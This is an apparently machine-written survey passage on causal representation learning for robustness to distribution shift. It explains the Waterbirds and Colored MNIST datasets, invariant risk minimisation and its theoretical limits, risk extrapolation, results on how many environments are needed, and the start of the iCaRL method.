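# Scene-level and object-level causal representation learning for robustness to distribution shift

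## What are causal and spurious features, and what are scene-level and object-level representations?

Causal representation learning is a field of machine learning that tries to recover the variables that act as causes and effects in a scene from raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph. Much of the interest in it comes from a common failure, in which a model does well on photographs from one location but badly on photographs from another because it learned features that go with the right answer only at the first location. Some researchers look for more dependable features in a single encoding of the whole image, while others encode each object separately before looking for causal variables.

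### The Waterbirds dataset

The Waterbirds dataset shows the failure in a simple form. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs in one collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The landscape therefore predicts the label well in these images, even though it has no bearing on which kind of bird is shown.

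Two labels and two landscapes make four groups of images of very unequal size. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, which has 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set this way because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images for a reliable measurement.

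They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, in the ordinary way. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It chooses the model parameters θ that make the average error on the training data as small as possible:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The trained model's average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, was 60.0%.

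The failure barely affects average accuracy because the rare groups make up so little of the data. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the landscape would score 95% on average and 0% on each mismatched group. A group of 56 images is about 1.2% of the training data, so a 40% error rate there lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. In a second run, Sagawa and colleagues put a heavy penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every training image. Average accuracy fell only to 95.7%, while worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. The failure did not show up in training error in the first run either, because the network had classified practically every training image correctly, including waterbirds on land, without learning a rule that carried over to new images. These figures come from a 2019 network and illustrate worst-group accuracy better than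 they describe current models.

The Waterbirds dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives this error as the reason two methods had higher worst-group accuracy on a deliberately harder version of the dataset than on the original. Small differences between methods on the original labels therefore deserve some caution.

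### Distribution shift, environments and invariant features

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and data after the shift are called out-of-distribution. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, uses the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. The shift occurs when the program translates requests from ordinary users rather than new United Nations documents, because the requests are more colloquial and use words with different frequencies. Arjovsky adds that the problem can't be solved without assumptions, since nothing learned from old data is guaranteed to hold for arbitrary new data.

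The assumptions usually concern environments. An environment, also called a domain, is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital or with one camera. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) treats a change of environment as an intervention, an outside change to one or more parts of the system that produces the data. It judges a predictor by its largest expected error over a set of such environments.

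A feature Φ(X) of the input X is invariant if the distribution of the label Y given that feature, P(Y | Φ(X)), is the same in every environment. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change. In Waterbirds, if the two kinds of bird were equally common, 95% of the images with water backgrounds would show waterbirds in the training set, compared with 50% in the test set. ERM can rely on such a feature because using it lowers the average training error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is instead designed to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

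A feature may keep its relation to the label in every environment considered, such as three hospitals, and lose it in a fourth. Schölkopf and colleagues note that if the observed environments do not cover the possible ones, the extra error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case.

### Why causes give stable predictions

Causality helps explain why some features should remain predictive in new environments. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations, where altitude A affects average annual temperature T. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so the joint distribution P(A, T) differs between them. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude, P(T | A), stays nearly the same because the same physics produces it in both countries. The reverse conditional, P(A | T), is less stable because it depends on how many high stations a country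 has.

A third variable makes the consequence for prediction clearer. Let H be what households near the station spend on heating, which depends on the temperature:

A → T → H

Each arrow stands for a mechanism, a process that sets a variable given its direct causes. The joint distribution is then a product of one factor per variable:

P(A, T, H) = P(A) · P(T | A) · P(H | T)

Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, as Schölkopf and colleagues state it, a change to one factor leaves the others as they were. Suppose that temperature is the label and the price of gas doubles. Only P(H | T) changes, and a predictor that uses altitude works as well as before. A predictor that uses heating bills too relies on

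P(T | A, H) = P(T | A) · P(H | T) / P(H | A),

which contains the altered factor. It goes wrong in the new environment, even though it was the more accurate of the two in the old one. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) has the same condition for a graph with both causes and effects of the label: for the label's distribution given all the features to stay fixed, the environment must not act directly on the effects.

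In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reverse this argument and use stability to find causes. They collect data under several conditions and keep every model whose predictive accuracy holds across all of them. With high probability, the causal model is among those kept.

The argument protects a predictor only against changes that leave the label's own mechanism intact. If someone moves the thermometers from the shade into the sun, that mechanism changes and P(T | A) changes with it, so altitude no longer predicts the readings as it did. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call a change in the function that links cause to effect concept drift, and their remedy needs samples from the new distribution. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) exclude this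 case by assuming that no intervention targets the label.

A fitted model can still predict poorly on new inputs when the conditional distribution is stable. The 2012 paper points out that learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where training inputs were plentiful but poorly where the new inputs lie.

### When the label causes the features

Images add a difficulty, because their pixels are seldom the cause of the label. When a person writes the digit 7, the intention to write a 7 produces the image, so that in this sense the label causes the features. In their 2012 paper Schölkopf and colleagues call the task of predicting a cause from its effect anticausal, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that many classifiers in machine learning seem to face tasks of this kind. The stable mechanism is now P(X | Y), and the classifier needs the reverse, which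 follows from Bayes' rule:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

This quantity generally changes when the label proportions, P(Y), change. Suppose a detector finds webbed feet in 90% of waterbird photographs and mistakenly in 10% of landbird photographs. If the two kinds are equally common, a bird with detected webbed feet has a 90% probability of being a waterbird. If only 10% of the birds are waterbirds, that probability falls to 50%. The relation between webbed feet and the label therefore changes even though the feet are part of the bird, not the landscape.

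Not every image task is purely anticausal, either. The 2021 review by Schölkopf and colleagues describes three ways handwritten digits might get their labels. In the first, the anticausal case, a writer is given the labels and produces images to match. In the second, the writer chooses the digits and records both image and label, so both are effects of that choice. In the third, an annotator labels finished images, so the image causes the label.

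Waterbirds is closest to the second arrangement. The species determines both the bird's appearance and its label, while the landscape was chosen to suit the label. The bird's shape is therefore not strictly a cause of the label. However, P(shape | label) stays roughly constant between training and test, whereas the share of waterbirds shown over water falls from 95% to 50%. P(label | shape) also stays roughly constant if waterbirds make up the same share of the data in both sets. If the shape fully determines the label, P(label | shape) stays constant even when that share changes. In image classification, calling a feature "causal" often means only that its relationship to the label is stable in this way.

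### Representations, latent variables and identifiability

In the weather example, someone had already chosen the variables. A photograph consists of pixels, and no single pixel represents a species or a landscape. A representation is a set of numbers r(x) that a function r computes from an input x, and that later steps, such as a classifier, use in place of the raw pixels. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) describes a good general-purpose representation as one that preserves as much information about the data as possible while separating the factors that produced the data. Those factors are latent variables, which are unobserved quantities such as an object's shape or the direction of the light.

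Schölkopf and colleagues set the research agenda for causal representation learning in their 2021 review, where they define it as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. They write an image as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where G is a non-linear function and there are far fewer latent variables S₁ to Sₙ than pixels. Each Sᵢ depends on its direct causes and its own noise term. The learner must recover these variables and the mechanisms that connect them from X alone.

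They propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis as a guide for the search. It holds that small changes in a distribution usually alter only a few of the mechanisms. In their example, a finger moves and a cube falls, which changes two positions but a great many pixels. A change of camera angle or lighting might alter every pixel. A representation in which ordinary changes alter only a few variables is thus a candidate for the causal one.

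Latent variables are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them up to stated harmless changes. Bing and colleagues allow two such changes, and count the true variables Z as recovered when the learned ones equal D·P·Z, where P reorders the variables and D rescales each of them. Swapping the first variable with the second is therefore harmless, and so is measuring a length in inches instead of centimetres. A learned variable that mixes the size of the bird with the brightness of the background does not meet this condition. Data from a single unchanging distribution are consistent with infinitely many solutions, as the 2021 review notes, so methods in this field require several environments, interventions or restrictions on G. Bing and colleagues show that robust prediction requires only that the complete mapping from image to label be correct, even if the latent variables are not recovered.

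### One image, two kinds of encoding

The Waterbirds dataset contains a few images with rare pairings of bird and background, such as a gull in a bamboo forest. A scene-level representation encodes the whole image and reserves no part of the code for any one object. For example, a ResNet-50 turns the image into 2,048 numbers, any of which may carry information about both the gull and the bamboo. A dense representation is a scene-level encoding with one vector for each image patch. An image 224 pixels square, divided into patches 16 pixels square, gives 196 vectors. Some cover mostly gull, some only bamboo and some the edge between them, but no single vector represents the gull as an object. Scene-level invariance methods look for a function of such an encoding whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. They must use differences between environments to separate the gull,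 which matters for the label, from the bamboo.

An object-level representation is a set of encodings, each meant to describe one object. For an image of a gull against a forest, it might hold one vector for the gull and one for the forest. When these vectors are learned, they are called slots, and Slot Attention is a widely used method for producing them. Another approach uses a segmentation model to outline the objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests outlines from both slot-based and segmentation models on Waterbirds and other data with misleading backgrounds. A method that works on separate encodings can, in principle, discard the forest's encoding and look for stable features in the rest.

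In their 2021 review, Schölkopf and colleagues justify this division causally, on the grounds that one can in principle intervene on each object in a scene separately. For example, one can replace the bamboo with an ocean without changing the gull, which is how Sagawa and colleagues built their dataset. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore treat object-centric learning as a special case of their programme, with viewing direction and lighting as further mechanisms alongside the objects. They also note that it may still be worth encoding objects separately when they usually occur together, such as a fork and a knife.

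Dividing an image into objects does not by itself separate causal features from spurious ones. The model still has to select the gull's vector as the relevant one, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* describes its own method as promising provided that the foreground object can be found reliably. A spurious feature can also belong to the object itself. If most waterbirds in the training photographs had wet plumage, the gull's vector would encode the wetness along with the shape of the bill. There is also no single right level of division, since a flock, a bird and a wing can each count as an object.

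In the comparison between the two formulations, "object-centric" describes how a model encodes an image, regardless of how the photograph is framed. Some computer vision papers instead use the term for photographs in which one object dominates the frame, and "scene-centric" for photographs that show many things at once. Every Waterbirds picture is object-centric in this second sense, even when a model encodes it as a single vector.

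## How do scene-level methods find a predictor that holds across environments?

The search for a predictor that stays optimal across environments comes from statistics, where the candidate features are a short list of measured variables and a program can test every combination. An image network has no such list, so the same training run has to both learn the features and check their stability.

### Invariant causal prediction

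Invariant causal prediction, developed by Peters and colleagues, uses stability to find causes. For each subset of the candidate variables, it fits a regression and tests whether the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted labels) have the same distribution in every environment. It reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

The weather station example shows why the last step matters. Suppose temperature is the label, the candidates are altitude and heating costs, and Austria and Switzerland differ only in their mix of high and low stations. Altitude alone passes the test. Altitude and heating costs together also pass, because gas costs the same in both countries, so heating costs depend on temperature in the same way. Heating costs alone fail, because the same heating cost predicts a different temperature when most stations are high than when most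 are low. The empty subset also fails, because average temperatures differ between the countries. Altitude is the only variable in both passing subsets, so the method reports it.

If the test wrongly rejects the true set of direct causes at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability, every variable the method reports is a direct cause. In exchange for this guarantee, the method often reports very few variables. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) found in simulations that the method rejected most candidates, including real causes.

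The method fails on images. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so an image of only 14 by 14 pixels with two colour channels, which has 392 input values, gives about 10¹¹⁸ subsets. The original method also assumes a linear relation between the variables and the label. More fundamentally, no subset of pixels is the right one, because causal relations presumably hold between the objects in the scene and not between pixels, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out.

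Equal residuals can also be too strict a requirement, even for a table of variables. Arjovsky and colleagues use this small system, in which X₁ causes the label Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both. For X₂, it is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. A regression on both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.091 and 0.909 in the first environment and 0.048 and 0.952 in the second. Only the regression on the cause, X₁, has the same coefficient in both environments. But the variance of its residuals is 10 in the first and 20 in the second, so invariant causal prediction rejects it.

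### The two-level objective of invariant risk minimisation

IRM drops the requirement on residuals and asks only that the best classifier be the same everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)
subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Φ is the representation, w is the classifier applied to it, and Rᵉ is the risk (expected loss) in environment e. The upper level is ordinary training, and without the lower level the problem would be ERM. The lower level requires that, in each environment, no other classifier using the same features has a lower risk than the shared w.

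For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, the condition holds exactly when inputs with the same feature value have the same average label in every environment where that value occurs. With two classes, the average label determines the whole label distribution, so the condition matches the definition of an invariant feature. A representation that maps every image to the same number also satisfies the condition if the class proportions are the same in every environment. The upper level excludes it by selecting the most predictive representation that satisfies the condition.

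### The practical version and its penalty

Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment again each time Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Φ now produces the prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative measures how the error in environment e would change if every prediction were scaled up or down a little. If scaling would reduce the error in some environment, then w = 1 is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. A larger λ puts more weight on invariance relative to accuracy, and at λ = 0 the method reduces to ERM.

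The classifier in this formula is fixed at 1 because otherwise training could shrink the features and enlarge the classifier to match, driving the penalty towards zero without changing any predictions. The penalty uses a derivative because the more obvious choice, the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, is a poor measure near the solution. If a representation contains X₂ multiplied by a tiny number, the best classifier multiplies it by a huge one to compensate. The distance therefore grows as the representation approaches the invariant one, and drops to zero only when X₂ is removed entirely.

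For squared error the derivative is E[(Φ − Y)·Φ], which is easy to check in the small system above. With Φ = X₁ it is zero in both environments, however noisy Y is. With Φ = aX₂ it is zero at a = 0.952 in one environment and a = 0.976 in the other, so no non-zero a works for both. Among all combinations aX₁ + bX₂, only X₁ and the constant zero make the derivative zero in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues tested larger versions of the system with ten-dimensional features, sometimes with a hidden common cause and sometimes with the variables scrambled together. IRM gave the most accurate weights in all eight set-ups, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

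### Risk extrapolation

A simpler relative of IRM compares the errors themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, add the variance of the risks to the ordinary training objective:

minimise over θ: Σₑ Rᵉ(θ) + β · Var(R¹(θ), R²(θ), …)

As β grows, only predictors with equal risk in every training environment keep a finite objective. Risk extrapolation gets its name from a second form of the method, which trains for the worst weighted mixture of environments and allows negative weights. With non-negative weights that add up to 1, such training protects only against conditions between those already seen. Negative weights extend it beyond them. If the risks are 0.1 and 0.2, weights of −1 and 2 give 0.3, which is higher than the risk in either environment. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in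 mechanics* (2022) reports that the variance form gave a smoother problem to optimise in practice. It also reports the inventors' claim that the method copes with covariate shift, a change in how often each kind of input occurs, where IRM can easily fail.

Equal risk across environments is sometimes the wrong target. In the small system above, the causal predictor has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so risk extrapolation penalises it, although IRM accepts it. Risk extrapolation suits problems in which the label is about equally noisy in every environment.

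### Colored MNIST

The standard illustration of IRM is a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0 and digits 5 to 9 a label of 1. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so that even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time. Finally each image is coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the final label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The rules available to a classifier therefore have these accuracies:

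| Rule | Training, colour agrees 90% | Training, colour agrees 80% | Test, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Averaged over the training environments, colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy and shape with 75%, so ERM favours colour. The invariance condition rules colour out because a red image has label 1 with probability 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single classifier based on colour can be optimal for both. Shape satisfies the condition because the corresponding probability is 0.75 in both environments.

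Combining shape and colour also fails the condition, because the probability of label 1 given both features differs between the environments. When both features point to label 1, that probability is 0.96 in one environment and 0.92 in the other. When shape points to 1 and colour to 0, it is 0.25 and 0.43. Because these last two values are below 0.5, the most accurate rule follows colour whenever the features conflict, so it does no better at test than colour alone.

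Risk extrapolation can also select shape over colour, by minimising the sum of the risks across environments plus β times their variance. If the risk is the error rate, colour has risks of 0.1 and 0.2, with a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025. Shape has a sum of 0.50 and no variance. Shape has the lower total only when β exceeds 80, so the variance penalty has to be heavy.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method and measured these average accuracies:

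| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ERM network's training accuracy exceeded 85%. No rule can do that on fresh images from those environments, so the network must have memorised some of the label noise. IRM achieved most of the test accuracy of a network without access to colour, falling about 6 points short.

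This result depended on test data that a real user would not have. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by performance on the test environment, while ERM's were arbitrary. They ran both methods 100 times with random settings and squared error, and IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose the model that best met the training objective, as a user without test data might, its test loss was notably higher than that of a predictor that always outputs zero.

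The 25% label noise is also essential to the example. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) studies a classifier with one stable input and one unstable input, and defines the signal of each as twice its accuracy minus 1. When the stable input is noisy, ERM relies on the unstable input whenever that input has the larger average training signal. In Colored MNIST the training signals are 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour, so ERM switches to colour. Colour's signal falls to −0.8 at test, and the switch lowers test accuracy by half the difference between the two signals, (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, which is the drop from 75% to 10%. The switch would have done no harm if colour's test signal had stayed above 0.5.

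Li proves that without noise, ERM with a penalty on large weights still gives colour some weight, but less than it gives shape, and never misclassifies an image in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues also expect ERM to do well when some predictor makes no errors, as is nearly the case when people label photographs by looking at them. They see more use for invariance when the label comes from elsewhere, such as when a program must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray. But ERM can still fail when labels are almost free of noise, as it did on Waterbirds, because a real network learns from finitely many images and a landscape can be easier to learn than the shape of a bird.

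Training environments help IRM discard a spurious feature only if they differ in how that feature relates to the label. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test of IRM on another coloured version of MNIST, in which each label had two colours. In one arrangement, the two colours appeared in a ratio of 60:40 in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. IRM did no better than ERM, although a network trained on grey images worked perfectly. If the labels shared no colours, as the description suggests, then colour determined the label in every training environment, so IRM's invariance criterion could not rule it out.

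### How many environments does the linear case need?

Two environments were enough to expose a single spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies the case of many spurious features. In its model, each label y is +1 or −1, and each image is x = f(z_c, z_e), where z_c are invariant features and z_e are environmental features. The function f never maps two different sets of features to the same image. The invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c in every environment, while the environmental features have mean y·μ_e, where μ_e depends on the environment. The paper assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective and not from sampling.

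When f and the representation are linear, whether IRM excludes environmental features depends on whether the number of environments E exceeds the number of environmental dimensions d_e. If E > d_e then, exceptional cases aside, every representation that meets the IRM condition and has a non-trivial classifier ignores the environmental features. If E ≤ d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also meets the condition and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective.

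Suppose there are two environmental features, the brightness and the blueness of the background, each with variance 1. For label +1, their means are (3, 1) in the first environment and (1, 3) in the second, with the signs reversed for label −1. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has a mean of 4 and a variance of 2 in both, so it passes the test perfectly. The sum has an error rate of about 0.2%, compared with 16% for an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. In a new environment where the means for label +1 are (−3, −1), the sum is almost always wrong.

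A third training environment with means of (3, 3) would close this gap. The sum has a mean of 6 there, and the means are equal in all three environments only if the weights on brightness and blueness are both zero. Each environment adds one equation, and the spurious solutions disappear when the equations outnumber the spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor built only from environmental features can meet the condition and outperform the invariant predictor in training. In their toy examples, this remained possible until the number of environments was close to d_e minus the number of invariant dimensions.

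The original IRM paper, by Arjovsky and colleagues, also has a linear theorem. For inputs with d dimensions and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent features), it requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. With 10 invariant and 100 environmental dimensions, that is 111 environments, compared with 101 under the newer theorem. The gap is much wider for images, where d is the number of pixels even if far fewer factors produced them. The older theorem also guarantees that an invariant representation of a given rank will transfer, but not that IRM's objective will select one of that rank. Both theorems' requirements look out of reach for photographs, since few datasets come from a hundred distinct environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call their bound pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

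### The non-linear case

Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion for nonlinear models such as deep networks. They draw a ball around each training environment's typical values of the environmental features, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's data. They then construct a representation that passes on only the invariant features inside these balls and all features outside them, where the predictor is the same as the one ERM would learn.

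In high dimensions, almost no training data fall outside the balls. With 100 environmental dimensions and one convenient choice of radius, the share outside is at most e^(−12.5), or about four images in a million. The penalty in the practical objective is on the order of that share squared, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. Distinguishing it from a truly invariant one would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. But if a new environment's mean is far enough from the training means, nearly all its data fall outside the balls, where the predictor makes the same decisions as ERM. If the environmental features are also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong on more than about 97% of inputs. The proof extends to risk extrapolation and similar methods.

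The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective hardly penalises it. It does not show that training would find it, and a network has no particular reason to draw balls around its training environments. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets a representation memorise where each one lies. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, every combination of shape and colour occurs in all three environments. Kamath and colleagues also cite a 2021 argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. This narrows the negative result, but a new hospital or camera may well produce images unlike any in training, and the theory offers no guarantee for those. Whether IRM helps on realistic image collections has to be tested on benchmarks such as DomainBed.

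### When the penalty misses the invariant predictor

The practical version can also fail, even with overlap. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Label noise is now 10%, and colour disagrees with the label for 20% of images in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Since the problem is symmetric, two numbers describe a predictor. Let a be its output when shape and colour both point to +1, and b its output when shape points to +1 and colour to −1.

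If colour disagrees with the label at rate β, the penalty is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² − (0.9 − β)a + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² − (β − 0.1)b = 0

The invariant predictor ignores colour, so a = b, and the equation then gives a = b = 0.8 or the useless a = b = 0. The equation also has two solutions with a + b = 1.25, which are a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the same values swapped. Because the equation is linear in β, any solution that holds at two values of β holds at all of them. Adding environments with other values of β therefore eliminates none of the four solutions.

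The extra solutions exist because the penalty checks one average where the full condition checks every feature value. At a = 0.956 the predictor is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree, at b = 0.294 it is not confident enough when they disagree, and the two errors cancel exactly. IRMv1 with a very large λ chooses whichever solution has the lowest training loss, which here is the one that uses colour:

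| Predictor | Training, colour disagrees 20% | Training, colour disagrees 25% | Test, colour disagrees 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and a heavier penalty makes this worse. This harms its confidence estimates but not its decisions, since all three trained predictors follow shape and classify every image alike. The example also depends on the noise level. At the original 25%, the same algebra leaves no extra solutions of this symmetric form, which is why IRMv1 found the invariant predictor there. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the new numbers, IRMv1 lost its advantage and did about as well as ERM. Its disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour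 separately.

They found two other weaknesses that affect even the full condition. Several predictors may be invariant, and the one with the lowest training loss can have the highest loss in other environments. In their example, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while another has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by environment. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks the second predictor, which does worse than the first wherever θ is positive.

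The other problem is that frequencies measured in finite samples almost never match exactly, so requiring strict equality may rule out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues started from three environments with 25% label noise and shifted the rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. The strict form of the practical condition then selected the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ can tolerate such noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

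### Other answers to the question of how many environments suffice

Some families of environments need far fewer than a hundred. Kamath and colleagues prove that if inputs and labels take finitely many values, and their probabilities vary smoothly enough with some underlying parameter (formally, analytically), then almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. This is consistent with the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues because a finite set of inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, and an unstable grouping matches across two environments only by a rare coincidence. Continuous features such as brightness and blueness allow infinitely many weighted combinations, and the weights can be chosen to fit whichever environments are available. The two-environment guarantee covers only the full IRM condition,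 and the corresponding proof for the linear version needs infinitely many environments.

A more recent line of work drops the invariance assumption and treats environments as random draws. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that training and future environments come independently from one source, and that at least one classifier in the learner's class has an error somewhat below a threshold τ, such as 0.3, in every environment. They assume no causal structure and no other relation between environments. Their learner picks the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across the training environments, aiming for an error of at most τ in all but a small fraction of future environments.

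The number of environments needed to find a predictor that holds across environments depends on the domain shattering dimension. This is the largest number of environments that the classifiers can split in every possible way, meaning that for each division into two groups, some classifier has an error above a threshold τ in every environment of one group and below τ − α in every environment of the other, where α is a fixed margin. The number needed provably matches this dimension up to logarithmic factors. The dimension is at most on the order of d·log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labelings a class of classifiers can produce. It can be far smaller, and it is 1 if all the environments are similar enough.

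Colored MNIST shows how much the sampling assumption contributes. With only the two training environments, the learner of Dwork and colleagues would choose colour over shape, because colour's worst training error is 20% and shape's is 25%, and it would fail at test. If one environment in ten had reversed colours and the training environments were a random sample, 29 of them would include at least one reversed environment with 95% probability, and one is enough to make shape the better choice. IRM is designed to select shape without a reversed environment, using the difference between colour's 80% and 90% agreement with the label in the two training environments. It can succeed with fewer environments, but only if the stable relation it finds also holds beyond them.

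All these results except the resampling example assume plenty of data from each environment. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes that the number of samples needed per environment is a fixed minimum plus an amount inversely proportional to the number of environments.

The proof is less general than Zheng claims. It allows the best classifier to differ between environments, yet assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data has an average training error no higher than classifiers fitted to each environment separately. In fact, the separate classifiers have an average training error no higher than the pooled one. If two environments gave opposite labels to the same images, any single classifier would be wrong half the time on average, however much data there was. So the rule applies at most where one classifier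 suits every environment. Zheng's bound for new environments also includes a term for their distance from the training environments, which more training data does not reduce. Once the average distance is moderately large, the bound exceeds the greatest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

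## Can the causal factors themselves be recovered from a whole scene?

IRM and related methods penalise a predictor without modelling the variables behind the image. Other scene-level methods model how latent factors, such as a bird's shape and the landscape behind it, produce the pixels. They then estimate these factors for each image and pass only the causal ones to the classifier. If the estimates are right, the classifier can't rely on the landscape because it never receives it.

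### iCaRL and its three phases

IRM has no guarantee for non-linear representations and classifiers. To obtain one, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed invariant Causal Representation Learning (iCaRL) in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, some latent variables cause the label, while the rest may be effects of the label or related to it only through other variables. The latents may influence one another in any way that does not form a cycle.

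The first phase fits a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder network and a decoder network. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over a few latent variables, and the decoder turns values of those variables back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the encoder's distributions close to a prior, the distribution assumed for the latent variables before the image is taken into account.

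An ordinary variational autoencoder does not identify the latents. If the prior is the same bell curve in every direction, one can rotate the axes and adjust the decoder to match. Two variables for size and brightness then become two mixtures of size and brightness, and the model fits the images equally well. The identifiable variational autoencoder of Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) removes this freedom by letting the prior depend on an extra observed variable. In iCaRL, the extra variable is the label y together with the environment index e:

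p(x, z | y, e) = p(x | z) · p(z | y, e)

Here x is the image and z is all the latents. The decoder p(x | z) is the same in every environment, but the prior over z changes. Suppose brightness varies twice as much in the second environment as in the first, while the spread of sizes stays the same. A rotation of the latents that leaves the first environment's prior unchanged would distort the second's, so the original axes can be recovered from the two environments together.

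Khemakhem and colleagues assumed that the latents are independent once the extra variable is known. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption because it would rule out many causal graphs. Suppose an annotator labels a bird "waterbird" if it has webbed feet or a flattened bill. Any waterbird without webbed feet must have a flattened bill, so the two features are related among waterbirds even if they are unrelated among birds in general. The prior in iCaRL comes from a general exponential family, a broad class of distributions that can represent such dependence.

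The second phase looks for the latents that directly cause the label. Lu and colleagues analyse the possible causal graphs and prove that all the direct causes can be found from the data. Part of the evidence comes from the environment index. If a landscape's agreement with the label varies between environments, as colour's does in Colored MNIST, the landscape can't be the label's only cause.

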